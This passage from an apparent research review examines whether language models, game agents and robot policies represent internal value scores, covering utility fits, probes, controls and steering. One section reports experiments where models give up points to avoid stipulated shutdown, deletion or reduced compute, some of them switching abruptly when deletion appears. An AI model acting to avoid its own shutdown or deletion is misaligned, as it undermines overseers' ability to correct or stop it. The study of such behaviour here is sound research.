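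Larger models did not clearly pass more often. Without reasoning, the smallest, middle and largest versions of GPT-5.4 passed 25.3%, 54.1% and 41.3% of the time. With reasoning, the rates rose to 58.2%, 74.3% and 58.6%, but the rate for GLM-4.5's hybrid version fell from 79.5% to 70.7%. Developers often train small models to imitate larger ones, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate. Where reasoning helps, the gain may come from comparing the options in writing rather than from a better internal score.

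We would expect the gap between 97.3% and 59.5% if the network compares statements by weighing their features, but a noisy shared scale could also produce it. Two versions of one statement differ in a single feature, so the network can compare them on that feature alone. To compare either version with an outside statement, it has to weigh different features against each other. On a noisy shared scale, two nearly identical sentences would probably have nearly the same errors in their scores, and those errors would cancel when the sentences were compared with each other.

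### Trading points against shutdown

Other experiments make a model give something up. *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (Keeling et al., 2024) starts from the hypothesis that pleasure and pain serve as a common currency in humans. Models played a game for points in which the prompt said either that the highest-scoring move would bring pain or that a lower-scoring move would bring pleasure. Some models gave up points as the stated intensity of the pain or pleasure rose.

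Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, replaced pain and pleasure with consequences that apply to AI systems. The model picks 1, 2 or 3 and receives that many points, but picking 3 also brings a penalty, such as shutdown, deletion or reduced computing power, whose severity runs from 0 to 10. A sixth version has no penalty, and picking 2 earns the model free time. The researchers collected 50 answers at each level from each of eight models.

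Mikaelson and colleagues tested eight models with six consequences, for a total of 48 combinations. Choices varied significantly with the severity of the consequence in 23 combinations, but only 5 met the criteria for a coherent trade-off, which required a sizable shift that never reversed. In 26 of the 48, there was no trade-off. The researchers conclude that current systems lack unified preference structures.

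A model's choices can still be coherent when they show no trade-off. Claude Opus 4.1 gave the same answer however severe the loss of computing power was, and a utility model can fit that pattern perfectly. Claude may score the extra point above any such loss, or it may just be following the prompt's instruction to maximize points. The criteria are also strict about reversals. GPT-4o's choices about deletion ranged from always picking one number to never picking it, but they did not shift steadily enough to count as coherent. With 50 answers per level, chance can produce small reversals.

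Claude Opus 4.1's results look most like separate heuristics. The model switched abruptly as soon as the severity of deletion rose above 0 and barely reacted to anything else. Mikaelson and colleagues interpret this as a trigger that responds to a specific threat, but the model could also be using a shared scale on which deletion is far worse than losing a point. An experimenter could test this by raising the reward for picking 3 to 300 points, then to 30,000. If the model uses a shared scale, a large enough reward should make it switch at a higher severity, whereas a trigger would still make it switch just above 0.

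### Agreement between measures

If a network has one underlying score, different ways of measuring it should agree. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this with several measures of what they call functional wellbeing, meaning that a model behaves as though some things are good for it and others bad. They showed each model pairs of conversations, formatted as if it had taken part in them, and asked which had made it happier. Separately, they asked it to rate each conversation from 1 to 7.

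Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, reports that the two measures had an average correlation of 0.47 across 42 models and agreed more in larger and more capable models. A correlation of 0.47 means that either measure accounts for about 22% of the variation in the other. Researchers at the Center for AI Safety provide stronger evidence. They optimized text and images to win forced choices, and found that this text and these images also raised the models' self-ratings and made their responses more positive. They take this as a sign that the measures reflect one underlying construct.

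Williams argues that the findings also fit other explanations, such as judgments about what is valuable, beliefs about how someone would feel, or role-play. A similar objection applies to the claim of a shared scale. A network that only registered emotional tone could pick the happier of two conversations, rate it highly and reply warmly to it. The three measures would agree, but the network might not use tone to choose between a mathematics task and a fiction task.

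Actions are a better test than questions about happiness. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) criticizes earlier work for asking models what they would prefer when the answer has no consequences. It measured what 20 models chose to do and found that all of them had similar preferences over questions and occupational tasks. In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) found that stated preferences correlated robustly with behavior in only some models. When they rephrased the questions in a wellbeing questionnaire, the models' answers generally changed. A model may therefore have stable preferences among tasks but describe its own state inconsistently.

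### A utility that fits and a utility inside the network

Suppose we give each of 500 options a random number and fill in a table with the winner of all 124,750 pairs. We then delete the numbers and build a network that contains no scores and only looks up the winner in the table. Its choices are still complete and transitive, and they don't depend on the order of the options. A utility model fitted to enough of the pairs will also predict the rest almost perfectly.

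The 97.3% accuracy within ladders counts against a simple table, because no language model could have memorized verdicts on statements that experimenters had just written. The network could still be following general rules. For example, utilities of 4 for A1, 3 for A2, 2 for B1 and 1 for B2 reproduce every choice made by the earlier rule that always prefers type A, but a network can follow that rule without computing them.

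A good fit still shows that one number per option summarizes the choices well. No set of utilities can reproduce a cycle, and if a network chose at random, a utility model would do no better than chance on held-out pairs. To find out whether the network also represents that number, Mazeika and colleagues trained probes to predict the fitted utilities from activations.

They also tried to change a model's utilities by training Llama-3.1-8B to answer pairwise questions like a simulated assembly of US citizens. Its agreement with the assembly on test questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. If one score guided both pairwise and open-ended answers, the open-ended answers should have followed the new utilities about as well as they had followed the old ones. They matched the option with the highest utility 36.6% of the time before training and 30.0% after, so most of the link between utilities and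 open-ended answers remained, but it was weak even before training.

Incoherence is no more decisive. In the worked example, x, y and z lie on a perfectly good shared scale and the network beats chance on every pair. But if an experimenter asks about each pair once, with fresh noise each time, the answers form a cycle with probability

0.73 × 0.66 × 0.16 + 0.27 × 0.34 × 0.84 ≈ 0.155

This is more than half the rate for random choice. Asking each question many times and taking the majority answer would remove nearly all of these cycles.

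Repeating the comparisons doesn't help if the context changes the scores. Suppose a model scores a task by adding its usefulness to its ease. Task x has a usefulness of 5 and an ease of 1, y has 3 and 2, and z has 0 and 4. The totals are 6, 5 and 4, so the model prefers x to y and y to z. Now suppose a prompt mentioning a deadline makes ease count three times as much. The totals become 8, 9 and 12, and the order reverses. If an experimenter mentions the deadline only when asking about x and z, every repetition will produce the same cycle, with x chosen over y, y over z, and z over x.

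The network in this example uses one scale for all tasks within each context. To detect this, the experimenter must ask about all three pairs under both prompts and fit a separate utility model to each prompt's answers. Both utility models will fit perfectly, but one will rank the tasks in the reverse order of the other. A network with a separate rule for each pair would still produce cycles under a single prompt.

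## Reading value from activations and ruling out simpler explanations

Researchers look for the scores behind a network's choices by training a probe to predict each option's value from the activations. The probe often succeeds, but it is hard to tell whether it detects value or something simpler that correlates with it, such as the topic of a task or the time left in a game.

### Choosing what the probe should predict

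One possible target is the network's own expected return. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2026) used the probability that a language model will answer a question correctly. If the model gets a question right in seven attempts out of ten, the value at the start is 0.7. This target matches the definition of state value, but measuring it takes many attempts, because a single attempt gives only a 0 or a 1.

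A shortcut for game-playing agents is to use the value head's output as the label, but these labels are only as accurate as the value head. *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (2018) found that value networks helped agents learn but did not predict the true value function well.

Researchers can also train a probe to predict an outside standard, such as a chess engine's evaluation or a person's judgment. These labels can be accurate and plentiful, but a probe that predicts them may show only that the activations encode the position well. The network's own valuation could be quite different.

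Gilg and colleagues used a utility fitted to the network's choices. This comes closest to what we want to find, because it depends on what the network picks, but it also reflects everything else that affects the choices. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, an earlier write-up of the same project, gives the example of GPT-OSS-120B, which refused about 35% of harmful requests. These refusals probably distorted the utilities of those tasks.

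### Layer, token, capacity and data split

Researchers usually train a probe at many layers and keep the best one. The best of many probes looks good partly by luck, so they should report its accuracy on cases they didn't use to select it. Gilg and colleagues fitted their probe on 4,000 tasks, used 1,000 others to decide how strongly to penalize large weights, and tested it on a further 1,000. In the model Gemma-3-27B, a probe at layer 2 predicted utilities with a correlation of about 0.6, and the correlation rose smoothly to about 0.83 near layer 30. Two layers are hardly enough to evaluate a task, so much of its utility must be predictable from its words.

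In most language models, the activations at a token can depend on earlier tokens but not on later ones, so a probe for a whole task should read a token that comes after the task. Gilg and colleagues read the marker that closes the user's turn, which worked better on Gemma than averaging over the task's own tokens. In a chess network, the choice of where to read is between squares. Xu and colleagues read their probe before the model had written any of its answer, so its output could not simply reflect the quality of the written answer. The probe was only moderately accurate at that point and did better at the end of the response.

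A probe's *capacity* is the range of patterns it can fit. A probe with too much capacity may compute the score itself instead of reading it from the activations. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word a random label and trained probes to predict those labels from a language model's activations. A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on parts of speech and 71.2% on the random labels. A small neural network reached 97.3% and 92.8%. The gap between the two accuracies, which Hewitt and Liang call *selectivity*, was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the neural network. The neural network's success is therefore much weaker evidence about the activations.

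*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that an overly simple probe can lead researchers to misjudge what a network has learned, and recommends more complex ones. This objection matters most when a probe fails. A simple probe that succeeds is less likely than a complex one to have computed the value itself rather than read it from the activations.

Gemma has 5,376 activations per token at each layer, more than the 4,000 tasks used to fit the probe, so without a penalty even a linear probe could almost certainly match any 4,000 utilities exactly, including random ones. The penalty and the separate test tasks are therefore essential.

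The split between training and test data also has to keep related cases together. Successive frames of one robot run look nearly alike, so all frames from a run should go on the same side of the split. Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success*, tested probes on robot policies with new runs of familiar tasks and with unseen tasks. On a benchmark called RobotWin, one probe had an R² (the share of the variation in the target that a probe accounts for) of 0.87 on new runs and −0.85 on unseen tasks, which is worse than always guessing the average.

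### What each control excludes

A probe's accuracy means little until we know how well simpler methods do. Four controls cover the most common alternatives.

| Control | Procedure | Explanation it excludes if the real probe does clearly better |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | Train the same probe on a copy of the network with random weights | The input already makes value easy to read |
| Text encoder or heuristic | Predict the same target from a general text model, or from a simple count such as pieces on the board | Surface content is enough |
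| Shuffled labels | Retrain the probe after moving the labels between cases at random | The probe can fit anything |
| Matched cases | Compare only cases with the same task or the same progress | The probe reads the task or the clock |

A network with random weights still preserves information about its input. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, notes that probes can decode significant information even from random features. In *Analyzing the Hidden Activations of Deep Policy Networks* (2021), an untrained policy network for picking up objects had activations about as structured as a trained one's when its input was a compressed code of the camera image, but less structured when its input was the full image. Comparing a trained network with an untrained one therefore matters most when the input is already well structured, such as a list of chess pieces.

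The input can also explain a difference between two trained networks. Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 16 video games, with policy and value networks that were either joined or fully separate. The separate policy network's features held 37% more information about state value, although those features weren't trained to predict it. The extra information came from the screens, because the separate value network influenced which situations the agent sought out, and those situations revealed more about value. The separate policy network kept about the same fraction of the available information as the joined one. Measuring the features alone would have suggested that it was better at extracting value.

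Comparing a probe with a text encoder is a fair test only if the encoder is strong. In the earlier write-up on Gemma, the probe's predictions for topics left out of its training correlated at 0.82 with the utilities. The correlation was only 0.35 for a small text encoder, but 0.63 for the base version of Gemma, before its training as an assistant. Gilg and colleagues later used a much stronger encoder, and the probes on their two language models still beat it. They also compared harmful and harmless versions of the same tasks. Both the Gemma probe and the encoder scored the harmless versions higher. When Gemma was prompted to play an evil character, the probe scored the harmful versions higher, while the encoder still favored the harmless ones. The tasks were the same, so their content alone can't explain the probe's reversal.

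Shuffled labels test a probe's capacity only if the researcher retrains the probe on them. The shuffle should also preserve any structure the probe might exploit. *Refit the Probe* (2026), for example, moves each sequence's labels as a block. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a stricter version for probes that predict success at different positions in a language model's reasoning. It shuffles labels only among states at the same position, so a control probe can learn how often each position leads to success but not which states do. All 50 real probes beat their controls.

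Matching matters because differences between groups can alone produce a high correlation. Suppose half the tasks are harmful, with an average utility of −1, and half are harmless, with an average of 1. Within each half, utilities have a standard deviation of 0.5. A probe that detects only harmfulness would then have a correlation of 1/√1.25, or 0.89, with utility, yet it could not rank any two harmless tasks. Checking the correlation within each half would reveal this limitation.

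### A search for value in Pong agents

Dumas, Laurito and colleagues looked for state value in agents that play Pong, and described their early results on the forum LessWrong. They mostly studied an agent with separate policy and value networks. To find value without labels, they adapted contrast-consistent search. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced this method to find what a language model represents as true, using the fact that the probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to one.

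Pong has a similar symmetry, because one player's gain is the other's loss. If a situation s has value f(s) for one player, on a scale from −1 to 1, the same moment seen from the other side, s′, should have value −f(s). Dumas and colleagues trained a probe f to minimize

(f(s) + f(s′))² + α[(1 − |f(s)|)² + (1 − |f(s′)|)²]

The first term enforces the symmetry. The second, weighted by α, pushes the outputs toward 1 or −1. Without it, a probe that always output 0 would be a perfect solution.

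The method found value-like directions in late layers of the value network. In the policy network, it found representations of which side of the screen the ball was on and which side the ball was approaching.

The formula helps explain why. Suppose the ball is on the opponent's side and the player has a slight advantage, worth 0.3. A probe that reads value correctly outputs 0.3 and −0.3, so the first term is 0 and the second is α × (0.49 + 0.49) = 0.98α. A probe that reads the ball's side outputs 1 and −1, and both terms are 0. The probe that reads the ball's side therefore has a lower loss for any positive α, which fits the finding that changing α didn't help much. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) proves a general version of this for the original method, showing that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can achieve the best possible loss, so the probe may find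 whichever feature is most prominent.

A researcher can try to remove the prominent features first. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) does this for language models by sorting the activations into clusters before normalizing them. Dumas and colleagues tried a simpler normalization but did not test it thoroughly. They think it might work in Pong but doubt that anyone could identify every prominent feature of a more complex game without labels.

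Dumas and colleagues also trained probes with the value head's outputs as labels, and these probes could read value from the policy network. However, the agents' value estimates stayed mostly level until the ball had passed a player, so a probe could match them fairly well just by detecting that the ball had gone past. Dumas and colleagues did not measure how closely the probes matched the labels. A probe trained directly on the screen would be a useful comparison. A reader of the post suggested creating artificial situations in which the paddle misses the ball by larger and larger distances. If the ball's path stayed the same, the output of a probe that reads only the ball would not change.

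The policy network may not have needed state value. Garcin and colleagues describe an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line and accepts or rejects each one. To act perfectly, its policy needs only two internal states, "accept" and "reject". The expected reward also depends on how many parts are left, which the policy can ignore.

### Signs of success in robot policies

Zhang and colleagues could label their robot data because each run either completed its task or failed. They studied vision-language-action policies, which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. These policies learn by imitating demonstrations, so they aren't trained to predict success. The researchers froze the policies' weights and trained linear probes on 311,719 frames from 1,400 simulated runs. The target was 0 for every frame of a failed run and 0.99 to the power of the number of steps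 left for each frame of a successful one. A frame 20 steps before success had a target of 0.82, and a frame 80 steps before had a target of 0.45.

The table gives R² for the best features from the policy Pi0.5 and for several comparisons.

| Source of the features | New runs of familiar tasks | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Pi0.5 | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| DINOv2 (image model) | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| CLIP (image and text model) | 0.67 | 0.51 |
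| Random projection | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Robot's own joint and gripper state | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Fraction of the run completed | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Task identity | 0.00 | 0.00 |

DINOv2 and CLIP, general-purpose models that were not built to control robots, come within 0.04 of Pi0.5 on unseen tasks. Pi0.5's best features come from its vision encoder, not from later layers. Most of the information the probe uses therefore seems to be visible in the picture. Zhang and colleagues instead emphasize the large gap between Pi0.5 and the bottom three rows.

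To control for task and timestep, Zhang and colleagues paired frames that shared both but had targets at least 0.20 apart. The main Pi0.5 probe ranked the frames correctly in 94.2% of 4,605 pairs, and the average across ten runs with different layers and random seeds was 92.2%. A probe that used only the task and the timestep would score 50%, so those two variables can't explain the result. The probe could still be detecting visible progress. At step 60, a robot that will finish in 20 steps may already be holding the plate, while one that needs 80 more may still be reaching for it. Running the same test on DINOv2 would show how much of the 94.2% a description of the scene can explain.

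The study's shuffled-label control adds little evidence. It randomly swaps which frame in each pair counts as the better one, without retraining the probe, so any probe, good or bad, would score about 50% on average.

If the probe reads value, its score should also depend on the goal. Zhang and colleagues kept the image and replaced the instruction with one from another task. With one probe, the original instruction scored higher in 53.7% of cases. The figure was 90.8% for placing wine on a rack but 16.5% for opening the middle drawer. With a different random seed, the overall figure fell to 45.5%. The probe responds to the instruction, but it doesn't consistently measure success at the instructed task.

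Zhang and colleagues then used the probe to select actions. Pi0.5 generated 16 action sequences, and a simulator ran the first five actions of each. If any sequences completed the task in the simulator, the selector chose the one with the highest probe score from among them. Otherwise, it put the simulator's reward and the probe score on a comparable scale, added them, and chose the sequence with the highest total. The robot then carried out the first five actions of the chosen sequence, and the process repeated.

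On a plate-pushing task, this raised success from 26.7% with the policy's usual choice to 44.3%, over 300 episodes each. Picking one of the 16 sequences at random gave 33.7%, so the selector itself added about 11 points. On the wine rack task, success was 35.7% with the usual choice, 36.0% with random picks and 44.0% with the selector. On the middle drawer task, the selector made almost no difference.

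We can't tell how much of the gain came from the probe, because the selector also used the simulator's reward and knew which sequences had succeeded. Zhang and colleagues did not compare it with a selector that used only the simulator, which would have settled this. Even if the whole gain came from the probe, the experiment would show only that an outside program can choose actions by the score, not that Pi0.5 does so itself.

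### A looped transformer and three evaluation errors

In *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, Kirin (2026) tested whether a language model's activations reveal which of two replies a person preferred. The model, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, is a *looped* transformer, which runs the same 48 layers four times for every token. The data came from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which the two conversations in each pair differ only in the final reply.

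The first version of the paper reported that a small neural network picked the preferred reply 95.2% of the time. A linear probe on the difference between the two replies' activations scored 84.5%, while a probe that labeled each reply separately scored 21.75%, far worse than guessing. Kirin concluded that the model encodes preference as a comparison between replies. The third version, from November 2026, corrects the three scores to 64.7%, 61.5% and 54.9% and withdraws the evidence for that conclusion.

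The 95.2% came mostly from the order of the replies. Kirin had always put the preferred reply first when testing the evaluator, which had learned to favor whichever reply came first. In a rerun, the evaluator scored 94.9% with the preferred reply first and 19.2% with it second. Suppose the evaluator rates the rejected reply 0.5 higher but adds 1.26, its actual average bias, to whichever reply comes first. With the preferred reply first, that reply scores −0.5 + 1.26 = 0.76, which the test counted as correct. With the order swapped, the rejected reply scores 0.5 + 1.26 = 1.76. Subtracting the second score from the first and halving the result cancels the bias and gives −0.5, which shows that the evaluator rates the rejected reply higher.

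The linear probe's 84.5% came from a leak between training and test data. Each pair supplied two examples, the difference between the replies' activations and the same difference with its sign reversed. Kirin split the examples at random, so a test example's sign-reversed copy could be in the training set, and a linear probe that gets one right gets the other right too. The same kind of split explains the 21.75%. For 74% of the test replies, the other reply to the same conversation was in the training set with the opposite label. The probe's output depended partly on the conversation, which both replies shared, so it tended to give the test reply the other reply's label, which was wrong.

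The second version fixed both errors, but its accuracy of 56.5% for the linear probe was too low. It kept only the first 384 tokens of each conversation, and in 615 of the 8,000 test pairs the replies differed only after that point. Another 34 pairs were identical in full. The probe gives a pair of identical inputs a score of exactly zero, and the test counted every zero as a mistake. Keeping the last 384 tokens instead and counting ties as half correct raised the accuracy to 60.6% with activations from all four loops, or 61.5% with the last loop alone.

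Always picking the longer reply scores 51.8%, and a model that uses length and the overall size of the activations scores 52.9%. The probe therefore uses some information beyond these shortcuts, but not much. It predicts a person's preference, so even a perfect probe would not show which reply Ouro itself prefers.

### Why a difference probe can't show that preference is relational

Preference could be a property of each reply, like a price, or it could exist only between replies, as in rock-paper-scissors, where no hand has a value of its own. A linear probe on the difference between two replies seems to test for the second possibility, but it can't. If h_A and h_B are the activations for the two replies and w is the probe's list of weights, then

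w·(h_A − h_B) = w·h_A − w·h_B

If a linear probe has weights of 20 and 10, a reply with activations 2 and 1 scores 50 and a reply with activations 1 and 2 scores 40, a difference of 10. Subtracting the activations first gives 1 and −1, and the probe's output is again 20 − 10 = 10. A probe applied to the difference in activations is therefore still scoring each reply separately, whether or not the researcher intended it to, so it can't represent a cycle such as rock-paper-scissors.

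When Kirin used the single-reply probe to rank the same pairs, it scored 60.8%, and the gap from 61.5% could easily be chance. A nonlinear probe can do more than subtract two scores, so Kirin also trained two small neural networks. The one that scored each reply separately picked the preferred reply 64.9% of the time, and the one that saw both together did so 65.6% of the time. The 95% interval for the gap between them ran from 0.0 to 1.4 points, which counted as unresolved under a rule Kirin had fixed in advance.

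Ouro processed each reply in a separate run, so its activations for one reply could not depend on the other, and any comparison took place in the probe. Even if the second network had done clearly better, that would not have shown that Ouro compares replies. To test whether a model compares options internally, researchers have to put both options in one prompt.

### What a well-controlled probe leaves open

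If a probe passes all these controls, the activations it reads carry information about value that the tested alternatives don't explain. The network may still not use that information. In Qwen-3.5-122B, Gilg and colleagues found a direction that predicted utilities with a correlation of 0.946, yet steering along it barely changed the model's choices.

The controls also don't show that the scale is shared, because a probe can build a shared scale that the network lacks. Suppose the earlier network, which scores type B in units ten times smaller, gives A1 and A2 scores of 3 and 1 and B1 and B2 scores of 20 and 0. Suppose also that it never converts between the two scales, and that each type's scores have their own activation, which is zero for the other type. A linear probe trained on both types can learn weights of 1 and 0.1, which give the correct values of 3, 1, 2 and 0.

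This probe would beat the untrained-network, text-encoder and shuffled-label baselines and would rank options correctly within each type. But the conversion is in the probe's own weights, and the probe could not have learned the weight of 0.1 from type A alone.

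## Deciding whether the network holds state values or action values

A probe for value may measure how good the network's situation is (its state value) or how good each of its options is (their action values). The probe can be accurate in either case, and either quantity can affect what the network does, but only action values rank the options.

### What each kind of value needs in order to rank options

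In the earlier chess example, the position had a state value of 57.5. A network that computed only this number could use it to resign lost games or to avoid risks when ahead, but not to choose between moves.

To rank moves by state values, the network would also have to predict the position after each move, which is a search one move deep. Researchers can therefore look for representations of both the predicted positions and their values.

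The prediction can also come from the researchers. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, had the language model gpt-oss-20b move through a text maze with a key and a locked door. They fitted a state value g, a weighted sum of the activations recorded in each state, so that it would predict the model's moves through the formula

P(a in state s) ∝ exp(g(T(s,a)))

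Here T(s,a) is the state that action a leads to. The researchers took T from the rules of the maze and recorded each state's activations when the model was already in that state. The fitted values predicted held-out moves, each in one of four directions, with 29.2% accuracy using activations from before the model reasoned and 45.2% using activations from after. Even perfect accuracy would not have shown that the model anticipates the next state, because the formula supplied that state.

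Action values rank options without any such prediction. Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues (2024), in *Stop Regressing*, describe the usual way to train a network to output them. The agent takes action a in state s, receives a reward r and arrives in state s′. Training then moves Q(s,a) toward

r + γ max Q(s′,a′)

where the maximum is over the actions available in s′ and γ, a number below 1, discounts later rewards. Suppose an action earns nothing immediately but leads to a state whose best action value is 60. If γ is 0.9, the target is 54, so a current estimate of 50 rises. The environment supplies s′ during training, and the network never has to predict it. Afterwards, the network can rank actions from the current state alone.

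Finding action values is therefore not evidence that a network searches, although it could compute them by searching. Nor is finding a value for the present state. Better evidence of search would be the values of possible future states, computed before the network chooses.

### What a policy reveals about values

A network's policy is easier to observe than its values, so it would be convenient to work backwards from one to the other. In maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which rewards an agent for varying its actions as well as for succeeding, the optimal policy satisfies

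log π(a|s) = (Q(s,a) − V(s)) / τ

Here π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s, and the temperature τ sets how evenly the policy spreads probability across actions. The "soft" state value V(s) equals τ log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/τ), which makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose three actions have values of 2, 1 and 0, and τ is 1. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by the total gives probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The soft state value is log 11.11, or 2.41. It is higher than the best action value because it adds a bonus for variety, 0.83, to the average action value under this policy, 1.58.

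Adding 5 to action values of 2, 1 and 0 makes them 7, 6 and 5. This multiplies each exponential and their total by about 148, so the probabilities stay at 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, while the state value rises to 7.41. A softmax policy therefore fixes the differences between action values within a state, but it doesn't put different states on a common scale. An agent can have the same policy whether its options are all terrible or all excellent.

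You can work out the size of the differences between action values from the probabilities only if you know the temperature. Action values of 4, 2 and 0 with a temperature of 2 produce the same probabilities as values of 2, 1 and 0 with a temperature of 1. If the temperature varies between states, equal differences in log probability do not mean equal differences in value.

The identity also can't show that a network computes action values at all. For any network that gives every action some probability, we can take the logarithms of those probabilities, add a constant and call the results action values. They will reproduce the policy exactly, even if the policy comes from a collection of habits.

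Xu and colleagues use the identity to motivate their search for value in language models. Their intuition, which they don't prove, is that a sufficiently capable policy may implicitly encode value. The worked example is a reason for caution, because the state value cancels out when options are compared, so a policy could choose without representing it.

One of their experiments shows how hard it can be to recover useful scores from probabilities. A language model solved math problems one paragraph at a time, writing four candidates for each paragraph, and a program chose which to keep. One version of the program scored each candidate by how much reinforcement learning had raised its log probability, an estimate of reward suggested by a result related to the identity. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, this version averaged 63.5% across three models, while picking candidates at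 random averaged 66.1%.

### Three chess players built from three kinds of prediction

In 2024, Ruoss and colleagues trained one chess transformer to predict action values, one to predict state values and one to predict only the teacher's best moves. The two value networks divide the range from 0% to 100% into bins and output a probability for each bin, and the program averages over the bins to get a predicted win percentage. The program chooses a move differently for each network. It plays the legal move with the highest value when using the action-value network, the move that leads to the lowest state value for the opponent when using the state-value network, and the move with the highest probability when using the third.

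The table compares small versions with 9 million parameters. "Ranking" is the rank correlation between the network's order of the legal moves and the teacher's, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The last two columns give playing strength as Elo ratings relative to the network trained on best moves.

| Trained on | Puzzles solved | Best move chosen | Ranking | Elo, same games | Elo, same number of examples |
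|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action values | 83.3% | 63.0% | 0.259 | +492 | +252 |
| State values | 77.5% | 58.5% | 0.215 | +257 | +264 |
| Best moves | 65.7% | 56.7% | 0.116 | 0 | 0 |

The action-value network did best in the first four columns, but it also had more training data. A position with 30 legal moves supplies 30 action values and only one state value, so a million games gave the action-value network about 1.6 billion examples, against 55 million for each of the others. When Ruoss and colleagues trained all three on 40 million examples, the action-value and state-value players were about equally strong, so we can't tell from a player's strength which kind of value it uses.

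The state-value player also relied on the program to apply the rules of chess and produce each next position. A network that did this internally would have to learn those rules. The action-value player needed less help, but it still needed a list of legal moves. Its training never included illegal moves, so when it could pick from all 1,968 possible moves, its choice was legal in only 0.5% of ordinary test positions. The network trained on best moves picked a legal move 99.5% of the time.

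That network also chose the best move nearly as often as the state-value player, but it ranked the legal moves much less accurately. Ruoss and colleagues point out that its training data left out all information about the other moves, and they suspect that training on the teacher's full distribution over moves would largely close the performance gap. Best-move training pushes the best move's probability toward 1 but does little to make the other probabilities follow action values. A network's ranking of moves it would never play can therefore be better evidence of its encoding than the move it chooses, although a network whose output ranks moves poorly could still hold more accurate scores internally.

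The largest action-value network, with 270 million parameters, reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast online games against humans. Its faults are typical of a player that compares scores. In overwhelmingly won positions, it scored several moves close to 100%, so it sometimes switched between winning plans and occasionally drew or lost.

The network's input also left out earlier positions, so it couldn't detect when a move would cause a draw by repetition. The researchers had the program set the win percentage of any such move to 50% before comparing the moves. This works because 50% means the same thing for every move. In the network trained on best moves, setting a move's probability to 50% would instead make that move one of the most likely choices.

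### A value axis that tracks confidence

Two studies from 2026 found something like state value in language models not designed to output it. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) looked for a direction in Qwen3-8B that represents how likely the model's current approach is to succeed. They used 300 synthetic conversations in which an assistant rewrites paragraphs to meet a hidden criterion, such as including a dash, and the user replies +1 or −1. The assistant eventually works out the criterion.

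Jiang and colleagues took the first paragraph after the discovery and subtracted Qwen's average activations before the successful word or symbol from those after it. In "I just ate a sandwich – and I absolutely loved it", for example, the successful symbol is the dash. On 25 new criteria, the resulting axis separated the two groups of tokens with an AUROC above 0.95. (AUROC is the chance that a random token from one group scores higher than a random token from the other, so guessing would give 0.5.) However, the second group always comes later, so a direction that tracked position might also pass this test.

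Position doesn't easily explain the other results. When Qwen solved competition mathematics problems, solutions with phrases such as "Wait" or "Actually" had lower readings on the axis, and the reading dropped just before the model backtracked. Steering toward high value reduced backtracking, while steering toward low value increased it. High-value steering also made Qwen more likely to predict that a partial solution would turn out correct, and it reduced the number of comments in its code.

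Jiang and colleagues then trained 50 copies of Qwen to prefer one word each, such as "accordion". They used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. With each word placed in the model's own reply, the target word had the highest reading on the axis of all the options in 21% of trials before training, about what chance would produce, and in 36.2% afterwards.

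The models' choices changed much more, from picking the preferred word 27% of the time before training to 88% afterwards. If the axis carried the scores that the models compared, we would expect the preferred word to have the highest reading nearly as often as the models chose it. Noise in measuring those scores could also make this happen less often, so the result is only moderate evidence against comparison.

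Readings from the user's list of options are more informative, because the model processes the options there before it chooses. In ten of the models, the preferred word had the highest reading in the user's list 19.3% of the time before training and 20.2% afterwards. Jiang and colleagues also steered an option's activations in the list, using the original Qwen. Without steering, the model picked the option about 38% of the time. Steering toward high value did not raise this rate, and strong steering in either direction lowered it.

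A second direction, the "boundary" axis, did affect the choice. It contrasts the paragraph after the first +1 with the successful paragraph just before it. Steering an option along this axis raised the selection rate from 37.7% to 44.1%. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the boundary axis represents how good something is, while the value axis represents the model's confidence in what it is doing.

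The boundary result is closer to what we would expect if the network compared options, but steering might just make a word more noticeable. Steering all the options by the same amount would be a useful control. If the choice depends on differences between scores, equal boosts should leave it unchanged, just as adding 5 to every action value did.

Other experiments have successfully attached value to an option. In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026), researchers steered models to associate a positive or negative state with one of two meaningless "zones", then turned the steering off. The models' later choices between the zones shifted in proportion to the steering strength, even when the visible text was identical. The failure of Qwen's value axis to influence choice therefore seems specific to that axis.

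Jiang and colleagues tested mainly one model, and they warn that the axis may include features peculiar to their synthetic conversations.

### Sparse value neurons

Xu and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict a language model's probability of answering correctly from one layer's activations. Training moved the small network's prediction at each token toward its prediction at the next token, and its last prediction toward the result, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. They then removed the inputs with the smallest weights and found that fewer than 1% of the activations were enough to predict success about as well as all of them. They call these activations *value neurons*.

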